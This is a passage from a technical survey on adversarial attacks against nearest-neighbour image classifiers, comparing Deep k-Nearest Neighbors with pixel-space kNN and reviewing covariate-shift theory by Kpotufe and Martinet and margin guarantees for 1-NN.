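| House numbers | Carlini and Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| Traffic signs | Fast gradient sign | 12.3% | 22.3% |
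| Traffic signs | Basic iterative | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| Traffic signs | Carlini and Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

The DkNN's vote correctly classified most of the images from Carlini and Wagner's attack. This is probably because the attack minimises the change to each image, so it stops soon after the network's prediction flips, when many neighbours still have the right label. The vote correctly classified far fewer images from the basic iterative method, though most of the DkNN's wrong predictions had low credibility.

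Papernot and McDaniel also counted the different labels among the 75 neighbours of each traffic-sign image at each layer. The number fell with depth for both clean and attacked images, but at the lower layers the attacked images had more different labels among their neighbours.

All three attacks targeted the network and ignored the neighbour vote. Papernot and McDaniel therefore added one that targeted the DkNN by changing an image until its first-layer representation approached that of a chosen image from another class. It succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST digits with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3 (about 77 on the 0–255 scale) and on 70.0% of house numbers with a limit of 0.1. Many of the altered images had become ambiguous or actually showed the new digit. This seemed to support the hope that fooling every layer requires changing what the image shows.

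### An attacked six, layer by layer

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, rebuilt the MNIST classifier with the same network and the same $k$ of 75, then attacked it by replacing the count of neighbours with a smooth approximation that gradient descent can optimise. As an example, they showed the five nearest neighbours of one test digit, a six, at each of four layers. For the clean image, all 20 neighbours are sixes. For the attacked versions, the first layer's neighbours are still mostly sixes, but the majority over all layers are fives, and in the last layer nearly every neighbour is a five.

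One digit is weak evidence, but Wang and colleagues found a matching pattern in accuracy over the CIFAR-10 test images. They ran the neighbour vote on one layer of a network at a time. Standard accuracy rose steadily from shallow to deep layers, while adversarial accuracy dropped steeply.

Sitawarin and Wagner also attacked an ordinary kNN classifier that compares pixels and uses the same 60,000 training digits as its reference set. The table compares the two classifiers under two attacks. One has an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2 (51 on the 0–255 scale), and the other penalises the perturbation's Euclidean length without capping it.

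| | kNN on pixels | DkNN |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean digits | 95.74% | 98.83% |
| Accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2 | 85.14% | 17.44% |
| Accuracy, $\ell_2$ attack | 9.89% | 0.00% |
| Average length of successful $\ell_2$ perturbations | 6.57 | 2.16 |

Sitawarin and Wagner suspected that the $\ell_\infty$ budget makes the pixel classifier look more robust than it is, because that classifier relies on Euclidean distance. The $\ell_2$ attack partly supports this, since it defeated both classifiers, but it needed perturbations three times as large to defeat the pixel classifier. Both attacks are heuristics that may miss smaller perturbations, so either classifier could be less robust than these results suggest.

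Papernot and McDaniel's attack on the first layer, run with the same budget of 0.2, left the DkNN with 88.91% accuracy. The attack was weak because its goal was harder than necessary. An attacker doesn't have to imitate one particular image at the first layer, or even get neighbours of the wrong class there. If all 75 neighbours at the first layer are sixes and all 75 at each of the other three layers are fives, "five" wins by 225 votes to 75. The same arithmetic may help explain why Wang and colleagues measured only 0.06% adversarial accuracy for a DkNN on MNIST, since they used the second and third convolutional layers and left out the first. They also used a larger budget, however.

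### What credibility can filter out

A defender could still refuse to classify inputs with low credibility. In Sitawarin and Wagner's experiment, about 55% of clean test digits had credibility above 0.9, and most attacked digits were below 0.1. Rejecting everything below 0.1 cut accuracy on clean digits from 98.83% to 91.15%, and 28% of the adversarial examples still passed at the budget of 0.2, rising to 43% at 0.3.

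Most rejections of clean digits result from how the score works. The score ranks each input against clean calibration examples, and about a tenth of new clean inputs will rank among the strangest tenth. A threshold of 0.1 can therefore reject up to roughly 10% of clean inputs on any data set, however good the network is. A lower threshold would reject fewer of them but let more attacks through.

Sitawarin and Wagner had not designed their attack to raise credibility, but they expected that simple tuning would do so. One of their own variants supports this. They set an $\ell_2$ limit equal to the average length of the perturbations from the $\ell_\infty$ attack, about 3.5. Accuracy fell to 0.59%, and the average credibility of the successful adversarial examples rose from 0.10 to 0.38, compared with 0.66 for clean digits. However, the $\ell_2$ attacks sometimes altered the digit visibly, and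 an image isn't an adversarial example if a person would no longer give it the original label. In one case the attack partly erased the line that distinguishes a six from a five.

### The same reference images in different spaces

A nearest-neighbour vote fails less badly in pixel space than inside the network, even though the reference images and their labels are the same at every layer. Whether clean neighbours give the wrong label therefore seems to depend on the representation, not just on the images being clean. This is an inference from accuracy figures, but a plausible one.

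Suppose that a reference six and a reference five differ by 0.5 along one direction in pixel space, which helps identify the digit, and by 10 along another, which reflects handwriting style. Magnifying the first difference and suppressing the second would help a network classify digits, so suppose a trained layer multiplies the first direction by 20 and the second by 0.2. The attacker starts with an exact copy of the six and moves it 0.5 along the first direction.

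| Space | Distance to the six | Distance to the five | 1-NN label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.5 | 10 | six |
| Layer | 10 | 2 | five |

Magnifying the clue moves the attacked image away from its own class. Suppressing the style moves it close to the five, because the layer has discarded most of the remaining differences between the two pictures. A layer that does both can turn a small change in pixels into a label conflict.

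*Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) provides a more controlled comparison. It again used MNIST and 75 neighbours, with Euclidean distance throughout, and varied only the space in which neighbours were found. One space was raw pixels. Each of the others was the third convolutional layer of a network, and these networks had the same architecture but different training objectives. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct its input from a compressed vector and needs no labels. A variational autoencoder is a probabilistic version. For each space, the table gives the average Euclidean length of the perturbation that changed the vote. It also gives the stretch, which is the largest factor by which the layer magnifies a tiny change to the input (formally, the spectral norm of the Jacobian).

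| Space searched | Clean accuracy | Perturbation needed | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 94.57% | 3.14 | 1 |
| Autoencoder | 95.09% | 3.07 | 1.47 |
| Variational autoencoder | 96.80% | 2.09 | 2.12 |
| Ordinary classifier | 98.70% | 2.11 | 26.24 |
| Classifier trained to cluster each class | 99.40% | 1.71 | 37.83 |

The neighbour vote was most accurate on clean digits, and most fragile under attack, in the network trained to gather each class into a tight cluster. This fits the toy example, but stretch is only a rough guide to robustness. The variational autoencoder stretches inputs far less than the ordinary classifier but is no more robust. Multiplying every feature by ten would multiply the stretch by ten without changing any input's nearest neighbours. A better measure would compare the stretch with the distances between classes in the same space.

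Sitawarin and Wagner repeated the test on CIFAR-10. With features from a normally trained network, an average perturbation of 0.14 was enough to change the vote, less than the 0.21 needed to fool the network alone. With features from an adversarially trained network, the perturbation needed to change the vote rose to 2.30, while clean accuracy fell from 93.0% to 79.5%. The classifier still searched among the ordinary training photographs. These figures come from a heuristic attack, which can perform poorly against adversarially trained networks. On MNIST, a different attack found much smaller perturbations for one adversarially trained network, but not for another that Sitawarin and Wagner had trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations, as they did for CIFAR-10.

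A further experiment produced guarantees that don't depend on any attack. If $d_{\text{own}}$ is again the distance to the nearest reference point of the input's own class, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to the nearest one of any other class, the margin of a 1-NN classifier is

$$m=d_{\text{other}}-d_{\text{own}}$$

If a network never increases the distance between two inputs, a perturbation of length $\|\delta\|$ can change each of these distances by at most $\|\delta\|$. The margin then changes by at most $2\|\delta\|$, so the label cannot change as long as $\|\delta\|<m/2$. In an autoencoder built to have this property, the average guarantee on MNIST was 0.96 for pixels, 0.86 at the first layer, 0.43 at the third and 0.39 at the narrowest layer. Clean accuracy rose from 96.8% for pixels to 97.5% at the narrowest layer.

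The margins shrink partly because the network can only preserve or reduce distances. It may shrink the attacker's perturbation too, so a weaker guarantee doesn't prove that the deeper vote is easier to fool. At the first layer, an actual attack found perturbations that were on average twice as long as the guarantee.

Wang and colleagues also blamed the network's representation. They took the drop in adversarial accuracy with depth as a sign that the features lack robustness, so their method starts from an adversarially trained network. They add an argument about covariate shift, which concerns what the reference set should contain.

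### Accuracy far below guessing

Wang and colleagues tested a DkNN on CIFAR-10 and found that its accuracy under attack was 0.06%, the same as the network's alone. Random guessing among the ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so the neighbours' labels were systematically wrong.

Suppose the attack sent every image into empty regions of the representation, where the labels of the nearest reference points had nothing to do with the image's true class. The vote $\hat y$ would then be independent of the true label $y$. Since the ten classes are equally common, its accuracy would be

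$$\Pr(\hat y=y)=\sum_c\Pr(y=c)\Pr(\hat y=c)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_c\Pr(\hat y=c)=\frac{1}{10}$$

Even a vote that is always "frog" would be right 10% of the time. At 0.06% accuracy, the vote almost never matches the true class. The neighbours of an attacked image therefore systematically belong to other classes, as they would if the attack had moved the image in among them, and are not just irrelevant examples from far away. This points to label conflict more than to a coverage gap.

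It does not settle the matter, because a vote can also go against the true class when there is a gap, as in the earlier two-coordinate example, where attacked A inputs ended up in empty space but closer to B. Distinguishing a gap from label conflict requires a measurement of distance or density. The closest to this is Carlini and Wagner's density score on CIFAR-10, which supports label conflict. However, it concerns a different network and attack, and a deeper layer than the ones Wang and colleagues searched.

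The credibility score counts neighbours' labels and ignores their distances, so low credibility is not evidence for a gap. If the first layer's 75 neighbours are all sixes and the other 225 are all fives, the attacked image could have close neighbours at every layer. Its credibility would still be low, because few clean digits have 75 neighbours with a label different from their own.

In this case, the reference set has few if any clean digits that look like a six at the first layer and like a five at the last. If the vectors from all four layers were joined into one, the attacked image could lie far from every reference point, even with close neighbours at each layer. So low credibility does suggest a coverage gap, but the gap may exist only when the layers are considered together. The DkNN searches each layer separately and adds up the votes, which discards the information about which layers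 disagreed. On this reading, Wang and colleagues are right that clean data fail to cover the attacked inputs, but within a deep layer the clean neighbours may be close and have the wrong label.

### Embeddings from large pretrained models

Many current systems run a neighbour search on the output vectors, or embeddings, of a large pretrained vision model, and DINOv2 is a popular choice. Like the autoencoder whose features did well on MNIST, DINOv2 learned without labels, in its case from a very large collection of images. Two papers from 2025 nevertheless suggest that its embeddings are not robust to adversarial inputs, although neither tests a vote between classes.

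In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) tested image retrieval, in which a system ranks stored pictures of buildings by their similarity to a query. They measured mean average precision, which is 100 when all the matching pictures come first. On the easy queries, the attack reduced the score from 82.1 to 0.6 for the smallest DINOv2 model and from 85.2 to 7.4 for the largest, which has about fifty times as many parameters. The typical change per pixel was under 3 on the 0–255 scale.

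The attack reduced the similarity between an image's new embedding and its original one, without targeting a particular wrong class. This alone removed nearly all the correct matches from the top of the ranking, so $d_{\text{own}}$ must have grown relative to the distances to other pictures. We can't tell from the precision scores whether the pictures that replaced the correct matches were close to the attacked image or just less distant than the correct matches.

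Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, attacked a detector of manufacturing defects. The detector stores DINOv2 vectors for small patches of a few pictures of flawless products. It measures the distance from each patch of a new picture to the closest stored patch, and gives the picture a high score, indicating a defect, if its most distant patches are far from the stored ones. Khan and Krawczyk report the probability that a random defective picture scores higher than a random flawless one, which would be 50% for guessing. With four reference pictures, PGD with a budget of 8 reduced this probability from 97.5% to 25.8% on a standard benchmark of industrial products. On two other benchmarks, it fell from 91.2% to 24.9% and from 78.7% to 32.1%.

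These results are also well below chance, and here the attack's objective explains why. It pushes flawless patches away from the reference set and pulls defective patches towards it. The flawless patches end up where there are no reference points, which is a coverage gap. The defective ones end up near reference points that represent flawless products, which is a label conflict. Both problems occur with the same reference set, network and budget, so which one affects an attacked input can depend on what the attacker wants the detector to report.

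## What does theory say about reference points drawn from another distribution?

The classic guarantee for 1-NN is that its error rate is at most twice the lowest possible, but this requires reference points and test inputs to come from the same distribution. Kpotufe and Martinet worked out what kNN can achieve when the two distributions differ. In their setting, there are two possible labels, and the reference set combines $n_P$ labelled points from a source distribution $P$ with $n_Q$ labelled points from a target distribution $Q$. All test inputs come from $Q$.

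For attacks, the clean training examples are the source points and $Q$ is the distribution of attacked inputs. Any adversarial examples that the defender adds to the reference set are target points. Kpotufe and Martinet don't consider adversarial inputs, so the claims below about attacks are inferences from their theorems.

### The transfer exponent

A kNN vote at $x$ is reliable if there are enough reference points close to $x$. Let $B(x,r)$ be the ball of all inputs within distance $r$ of $x$, and let $\Delta$ be the diameter of the space, the largest distance between any two inputs. The pair $(P,Q)$ has *transfer exponent* $\gamma$ if, for some constant $C_\gamma$ between 0 and 1, every typical target input $x$ and every radius $r$ up to $\Delta$ satisfy

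$$P(B(x,r))\ \ge\ C_\gamma\left(\frac{r}{\Delta}\right)^{\gamma} Q(B(x,r))$$

The source may put less mass around $x$ than the target does, and the shortfall may grow as the ball shrinks, but no faster than the power $\gamma$ allows. Suppose $\gamma=2$, $C_\gamma=1$, and a ball of radius $\Delta/10$ contains 5% of the target's mass. The ball must then contain at least 0.05% of the source's mass, or an average of at least 25 points out of 50,000. A source-target pair that satisfies the inequality for one value of $\gamma$ also satisfies it for every larger value, so the smallest such value is the one that matters.

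The table gives some examples, most of them based on cases that Kpotufe and Martinet discuss.

| Source $P$ | Target $Q$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Density at least a fixed fraction of $Q$'s everywhere | Any | 0 |
| Density proportional to $x^2$ on $[-1,1]$ | Uniform on $[-1,1]$ | 2 |
| Uniform on a square | Uniform on a line across the square | 1 |
| Uniform on a line across a square | Uniform on the square | ∞ |
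| Density proportional to $\exp(-1/\lvert x\rvert)$ on $[-1,1]$ | Uniform on $[-1,1]$ | ∞ |

When $\gamma=0$, the density ratio is bounded, as work on covariate shift usually assumes. If the source density is proportional to $x^2$, the ratio is infinite at zero, but every interval around zero still contains source mass. The interval from −0.1 to 0.1 contains 10% of the target mass and 0.1% of the source mass.

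The line and the square show that the exponent depends on which distribution is the source and which is the target. Points spread over the square come arbitrarily close to every point on the line, so they help classify inputs there, but points on the line never get close to most of the square. In general, $\gamma$ is the difference in dimension when the target occupies a lower-dimensional part of the source's region, and it is infinite when the target has the higher dimension or extends to places where the source has no mass. It can also be infinite when both distributions cover the same region, if the source density falls towards zero faster than any power of the distance, as in the last row.

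Total variation distance is a poor guide to how useful reference points from another distribution are. A line has zero area, so the total variation distance between the line and the square is at its maximum of 1, yet $\gamma$ is only 1 in the favourable direction. The distance of at least 0.92 between clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images therefore doesn't show that clean reference points are useless.

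### How many target points is a source point worth?

The error rates depend on three more quantities. Let $\eta(x)$ again be the probability of label 1 at $x$. The smoothness $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, limits how quickly this probability can change. The difference $|\eta(x)-\eta(x')|$ is at most a constant times the distance between $x$ and $x'$ raised to the power $\alpha$. The noise parameter $\beta$ describes how rare borderline inputs are. The chance that $\eta$ lies within $t$ of one half, without being exactly one half, is at most a constant times $t^\beta$. The third quantity, $d$, is the dimension of the region the target occupies.

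Kpotufe and Martinet bound the excess error, which is the classifier's error rate on $Q$ minus the lowest rate that any classifier could achieve. With a suitable $k$, the excess error of kNN is at most a constant times

$$N^{-(\beta+1)/d_0},\qquad\text{where}\quad N=n_Q+n_P^{\,d_0/(d_0+\gamma/\alpha)}$$

Here $d_0=2+d/\alpha$ if the target is spread fairly evenly over its region, and $d_0=2+\beta+d/\alpha$ if it may be uneven. They also prove that, under mild conditions, no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, even one given the exact distributions of the unlabelled inputs under both $P$ and $Q$.

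A rough calculation explains the formula. Suppose that there are only source points and the target is evenly spread. A ball of radius $r$ around a target input has target mass of about $r^d$, so its source mass is at least about $r^{d+\gamma}$. For the ball to contain $k$ source points, we need $n_P\,r^{d+\gamma}\approx k$. The classifier estimates $\eta(x)$ by the share of these $k$ neighbours with label 1. Their distance from $x$ adds an error of about $r^\alpha$, and chance variation in $k$ labels adds about $1/\sqrt k$. The two errors are equal when $k=r^{-2\alpha}$. Then $n_P\approx r^{-(2\alpha+d+\gamma)}$, and the error in the estimate of $\eta$ is about

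$$t=r^\alpha\approx n_P^{-1/(2+d/\alpha+\gamma/\alpha)}=n_P^{-1/(d_0+\gamma/\alpha)}$$

The same argument for target points alone, with $\gamma=0$, gives $n_Q^{-1/d_0}$. An error of size $t$ in the estimate of $\eta$ changes the predicted label only where $\eta$ is within $t$ of one half. Such inputs have probability about $t^\beta$, and a wrong label on any of them raises the chance of error by at most $2t$, so the excess error is about $t^{\beta+1}$.

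Setting the source and target errors equal gives $n_Q=n_P^{d_0/(d_0+\gamma/\alpha)}$, the number of target points that would give the same error as the source sample. The table gives this number for 50,000 source points, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, with $\alpha=1$ and $d_0=12$, the values for an evenly spread target with ten dimensions. The figures ignore all constants.

| $\gamma$ | Value of 50,000 source points, in target points |
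|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 |
| 1 | about 21,750 |
| 4 | about 3,340 |
| 12 | about 224 |
| 36 | about 15 |
| ∞ | about 1 |

Suppose the defender now adds 5,000 target points and $\beta=1$, so the bound on the excess error is inversely proportional to the sixth root of the total. The bound drops by less than 2% at $\gamma=0$, about 41% at $\gamma=12$, and about 76% when $\gamma$ is infinite. In every case, halving it from there takes 64 times as many points.

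### Attacked images off the surface of clean data

Kpotufe and Martinet remark that high-dimensional data is often very structured. Suppose clean images lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and adversarial perturbations push images off it. Then some small ball around each attacked image contains no clean images, however many the defender collects, so $\gamma$ is infinite.

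In this case, without any target points, the worst-case excess error stays above a fixed positive constant no matter how large $n_P$ is. With $n_Q$ target points, it falls as $(1+n_Q)^{-(\beta+1)/d_0}$. This is the best theoretical argument for Wang and colleagues' proposal, because the whole clean training set counts as only about one target point, while each adversarial example counts as one by itself.

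How many adversarial examples the defender needs depends on the dimension of the attacked images. A deterministic attack adds one perturbation to each image, so the attacked images plausibly have no higher dimension than the clean ones, even though they lie elsewhere. A randomized attack could spread the attacked images over many more dimensions. If they were spread evenly over 100 dimensions, with $\alpha=\beta=1$, then $d_0$ would be 102 and halving the bound would take $2^{51}$, or about two million billion, times as many points. The theory therefore supports adding adversarial examples only if their distribution has few enough dimensions to sample adequately.

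In practice, many test inputs may be clean. Kpotufe and Martinet extend their result to the case where the source fails to cover a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the target. The uncovered part adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the excess error, so if a tenth of the inputs are attacked, poor coverage adds at most ten percentage points. The classifier that achieves this rate uses a smaller $k$ in the uncovered region, where only target points help, so using it requires knowing where that region is.

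Kpotufe and Martinet also give a rule for choosing which target points to label, which would work for extending a reference set. The reference set starts as all the source points. The rule then considers each target point along with its $2k$ nearest neighbours in the combined data, and adds the point if fewer than $k$ of these neighbours are already in the set. Where clean examples are plentiful, it adds few points or none. Using the rule with a range of values of $k$ gives nearly the same error rates without requiring knowledge of $\gamma$. The rule was designed to reduce labelling. A defender who makes adversarial examples from labelled images already knows their labels, but could still use the rule to keep the reference set small.

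### What the exponent leaves out

The transfer exponent describes what happens in ever smaller balls. With a finite reference set, it can mislead in both directions.

Suppose clean inputs lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, with class A between 0 and 1 and class B between 2 and 3. An attack lifts every input to a height of 0.1 without changing its true label. No clean point lies within 0.05 of any attacked input, so $\gamma$ is infinite. But with enough clean points, the closest one to each attacked input is almost directly below it and has the right label, so 1-NN makes no mistakes.

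Suppose that one clean input in a million falls in the region where the attacked inputs lie, and that these rare clean inputs have the same distribution as the attacked ones. The source density is then at least a millionth of the target density everywhere, so $\gamma=0$, the most favourable value. But a training set of 50,000 has on average only 0.05 points in that region. This shortfall appears only in the constant $C_\gamma$, which the exchange rates in the table omit.

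The first example doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the worst case over all pairs of distributions with the given parameters. Kpotufe and Martinet prove that no method can do better by constructing pairs in which, for $\alpha=1$, the probability of label 1 is within 0.03 of one half everywhere. When the probability is this close to one half, a small change in the input can change which label is more likely. Handwritten digits are rarely so ambiguous. If the true label is constant within the perturbation budget and the classes are far enough apart, clean neighbours can still give the right label when $\gamma$ is infinite.

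### Changed labels and a moving target

The theorem assumes that $\eta$ is the same under both distributions, which rules out a label conflict. Kpotufe and Martinet relax this slightly by letting the two functions differ by up to $\varepsilon$ at any input, which adds $2C_\beta(2\varepsilon)^{\beta+1}$ to the bound on the excess error. Here $C_\beta$ is the constant in the condition on borderline inputs. If $\eta$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over the target, we can take $\beta=1$ and $C_\beta=2$. Then $\varepsilon=0.05$ adds 0.04 to the bound, while $\varepsilon=0.25$ adds 1, which makes the bound uninformative because the excess error can't exceed 1.

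A label conflict can change the probability of a label from nearly 1 to nearly 0, a much larger change than this extension can handle. Adding points to the reference set also doesn't change the extra term.

A small excess error does not guarantee a low total error. If a conflict limits the best possible accuracy to 50%, a classifier with no excess error still gets half of the inputs wrong.

The $n_Q$ target points must be independent draws from the distribution that produces the test inputs. If the attacker changes that distribution, adversarial examples from the old attack also become source points, with their own transfer exponent.

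### Fewer neighbours where data is sparse

Kpotufe and Martinet's basic classifier uses the same $k$ everywhere. Zamolodtchikov and Hang (2024), in *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift*, let $k$ depend on how dense the source data is around the test input. They study regression and predict the average of the neighbours' values. With labels of 0 and 1, this average estimates $\eta$.

Their method first estimates the density at $x$ as $\ell/(nR^d)$, where $R$ is the distance from $x$ to the $\ell$-th closest of $n$ reference points. It then takes a number of neighbours proportional to this density raised to the power $2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)$, with a minimum of about $\log n$. With $\alpha=1$ and $d=10$, doubling $R$ divides the density estimate by 1,024 and the number of neighbours by about 3.2, for example from 75 to about 24.

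The benefit appears when the target has heavier tails than the source, so that extreme inputs are more common in testing than in the reference set. The transfer exponent is infinite in this case, which suggests that source points are useless. Zamolodtchikov and Hang replace it with a *density ratio exponent*, written $s$ here. If $p$ and $q$ are the densities of $P$ and $Q$, it is a positive number for which

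$$\int\frac{q(x)}{p(x)^{s}}\,dx<\infty$$

Unlike $\gamma$, a larger $s$ means better coverage. The squared error of the prediction is at most of order $(\log n/n)^{\rho}$, where $\rho$ depends on the method:

$$\rho_{\text{fixed }k}=\min\left(\frac{s}{s+1},\ \frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha+d}\right)\qquad \rho_{\text{local }k}=\min\left(s,\ \frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha+d}\right)$$

For example, if the source and target distributions are exponential, with densities proportional to $e^{-x}$ and $e^{-0.7x}$ respectively, any $s$ below 0.7 is possible. With $\alpha=1$ and $d=1$, $\rho$ is about 0.41 for a fixed $k$ and 0.67 for a local $k$. For 50,000 source points, the corresponding bounds on the squared error are about 0.031 and 0.0036, ignoring constants. The shift does not slow the local method's rate here, even though the target has the heavier tail.

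They also analyse a two-sample version that chooses the number of neighbours separately for source and target points. In a defended classifier, clean examples would then contribute fewer votes in regions where they are sparse, and adversarial examples would contribute more where they are dense.

This refinement doesn't help with attacked images that lie entirely off the surface of clean data. Zamolodtchikov and Hang note that if the source and target have no region in common, the error of any prediction from source points alone stays above a constant. Their theorems also require both distributions to have densities in the full space, but clean images confined to a lower-dimensional surface have no density in pixel space.

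### Estimating an average over the target

*Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer* (Viel, 2026) allows data on lower-dimensional surfaces but addresses the easier problem of estimating an average over the target distribution, such as the share of inputs with label 1 or the average loss of a classifier. The estimate uses $n$ labelled source points and $m$ unlabelled target inputs. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each target input the average value of its $k$ closest source points, then averages these values over all the target inputs.

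A single neighbour can be enough to estimate an average. Suppose label 1 has a probability of 0.7 everywhere. The nearest neighbour's label then differs from the input's own label 42% of the time ($2\times0.7\times0.3$), but about 70% of the neighbours' labels are 1, so the estimated share is right. Good estimates of an average therefore don't imply that 1-NN classifies individual inputs well.

In the simplest version of Viel's theorem, the mean squared error is at most a constant times

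$$\frac1m+\frac1n+\left(\frac kn\right)^{\min(1,\,2\alpha/d)}$$

so $k=1$ gives the smallest bound. With $n=50{,}000$ and $\alpha=1$, the last term is 0.00002 in two dimensions but about 0.11 in ten. A variant that fits a polynomial to the neighbours' values can restore the faster rate in higher dimensions if the underlying function is smooth enough.

Earlier results usually assumed a bounded region in which the source density $p$ stays above some positive minimum. Viel instead requires the integrals of $q^2/p$ and $q/\sqrt p$ to be finite, where $q$ is the target density. The target's tail may then be heavier than the source's, but roughly less than twice as heavy. When Viel weakens these conditions, the error can shrink more slowly than $1/n$ for every estimator, and no amount of smoothness makes up for the poor coverage.

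In the more general theorems, the rate depends on the dimension of the data, which the user doesn't need to know, instead of the dimension of the surrounding space. If clean images lay on a four-dimensional surface, the rate would depend on those four dimensions and not on the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture. But these theorems require the target distribution to put no mass where the source has none, so an attack that moves every image off the clean surface violates their conditions as well.

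## When is a clean reference set enough?

Clean examples are enough when an input lies much closer to reference points of its own class than to those of any other class. Then a small perturbation can't change a 1-NN prediction, however unusual it makes the input. Hagai and Weiss (2024) prove this in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, and report that 1-NN with only clean images withstands some attacks better than adversarially trained networks do. These findings and older results on the geometry of nearest neighbours make the best case against Wang, Chen and Hero's claim that clean neighbours misinform the vote.

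### The margin theorem

The theorem uses the margin $m(x)=d_{\text{other}}(x)-d_{\text{own}}(x)$, as do the earlier guarantees for the autoencoder. When the margin is positive, 1-NN labels $x$ correctly, and no perturbation of Euclidean length below $m(x)/2$ changes the label.

The proof is also the same. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation $\delta$ can change each of the two distances by at most $\|\delta\|$, so

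$$m(x+\delta)\ \ge\ m(x)-2\|\delta\|$$

which is positive as long as $\|\delta\|<m(x)/2$.

Suppose the reference set has two points on a line, one at 0 labelled A and one at 1 labelled B. An input of class A at 0.3 is 0.3 from the first point and 0.7 from the second. Its margin is the difference, 0.4, and a shift of less than half the margin, 0.2, cannot change its label. A shift of exactly 0.2 towards the second point puts the input at 0.5, halfway between the two, and any larger shift in that direction changes its label to B.

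The theorem holds however the attacker chose the perturbation, and whether or not attacked inputs follow the same distribution as the reference set. Training images have $d_{\text{own}}=0$ because they are in the reference set, so if the closest pair of images from different classes is a distance $g$ apart, every training image is safe from perturbations up to $g/2$. For test images, the same guarantee holds only in the limit as the reference set grows indefinitely and each test image has a neighbour of its own class arbitrarily close by.

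An $\ell_\infty$ budget needs a larger margin because small changes to many pixels can add up to a large Euclidean distance. For CIFAR-10 on the 0–255 scale, a budget of 8 allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 443, so the theorem covers only images with a margin above 886.

### Experiments on images

Hagai and Weiss compared 1-NN on pixels with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises changes in the network's output when an image changes slightly. They made 135 two-class problems, such as dog or frog, from all 45 pairs of classes in each of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing). They trained TRADES against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for the other two, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The $\ell_2$ attacks had budgets of 1.74 for CIFAR-10 and 8.4 for the other two, equal to the $\ell_2$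 length of a perturbation that changes every pixel by the full $\ell_\infty$ budget. The table gives average accuracy on test images, with TRADES tuned for each problem.

| Data | Classifier | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1-NN | 75.1% | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 92.7% | 73.4% | 27.9% |
| MNIST | 1-NN | 99.6% | 79.4% | 85.4% |
| MNIST | TRADES | 99.9% | 97.1% | 0.7% |
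| Fashion-MNIST | 1-NN | 97.4% | 72.7% | 71.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | TRADES | 97.0% | 79.1% | 2.1% |

TRADES does better than 1-NN against the kind of attack it trained on, but worse against the other kind. Its accuracy also depends heavily on tuning. With its recommended settings, TRADES reached only 58.5% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack on CIFAR-10, about the same as 1-NN. Training against both kinds of attack at once hardly helped against the $\ell_2$ attack, leaving accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 28.6%.

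On CIFAR-10, 1-NN keeps more than three quarters of its clean accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, even though its reference set contains no adversarial examples. Most of its errors under attack are on images it also misclassifies without the attack. This is evidence against the idea that classifying attacked inputs always requires adversarial examples in the reference set.

The $\ell_2$ results for MNIST are less convincing. Every perturbation within the $\ell_\infty$ budget is also within the $\ell_2$ budget, so 1-NN can't be more accurate under the $\ell_2$ attack on the same images. Yet its reported accuracy is 85.4% under $\ell_2$ and 79.4% under $\ell_\infty$, although Hagai and Weiss describe the 1-NN calculation as exact. In Sitawarin and Wagner's experiments, perturbations with an average length of 6.57 reduced a pixel kNN's accuracy on MNIST to below 10%, though with ten classes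 and 75 neighbours. A perturbation of length 8.4 can also turn 70 pixels from black to white, which could make a 1 into a 7, and a classifier would then be right to change its answer.

Hagai and Weiss also tested 69 pretrained CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness. All had trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and one had used 50 million extra images from a generative model. 1-NN beat almost all of them under the $\ell_2$ attack, and under the $\ell_\infty$ attack on training images. Hagai and Weiss report this comparison only as a plot, but they mention one network whose accuracy fell below 5% under the $\ell_2$ attack. The $\ell_2$ budget of 1.74 is about three and a half times the 0.5 that RobustBench uses, though they call these perturbations only slightly different from those in training.

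1-NN on pixels still isn't a good image classifier. It gets 75.1% clean accuracy on a two-class CIFAR-10 task, where guessing gives 50%. Hagai and Weiss don't recommend it for practical use and suggest looking for other feature spaces where 1-NN is both accurate and robust.

### Overlapping classes

An earlier result seems to contradict this. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) prove that kNN with a fixed $k$ can lose all its robustness as the reference set grows. (This is Yizhen Wang, not the Ren Wang who proposed DAEkNN.) They measure robustness by the *robustness radius*, the distance from an input to the closest point that the classifier labels differently. The radius at $x$ shrinks to zero if both labels have positive probability at $x$, the inputs have a density, and the label probability is continuous around $x$.

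A large reference set gives the attacker many neighbourhoods to choose from. Suppose $k=3$ and label 0 has a probability of 0.1 everywhere near $x$. The probability that a given group of three neighbours all have label 0 is 0.001. But if there are 5,000 separate groups near $x$, the probability that at least one is all zeros is $1 - 0.999^{5000}$, or about 99.3%. The attacker only has to move $x$ to the middle of such a group. As the reference set grows, 5,000 groups fit into a smaller ball around $x$.

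This weakness does not show up in ordinary accuracy. In the same example, the best possible classifier has an error rate of 10%, and the accuracy of 1-NN converges to $1-2(0.1)(0.9)=82\%$ while its robustness radius goes to zero.

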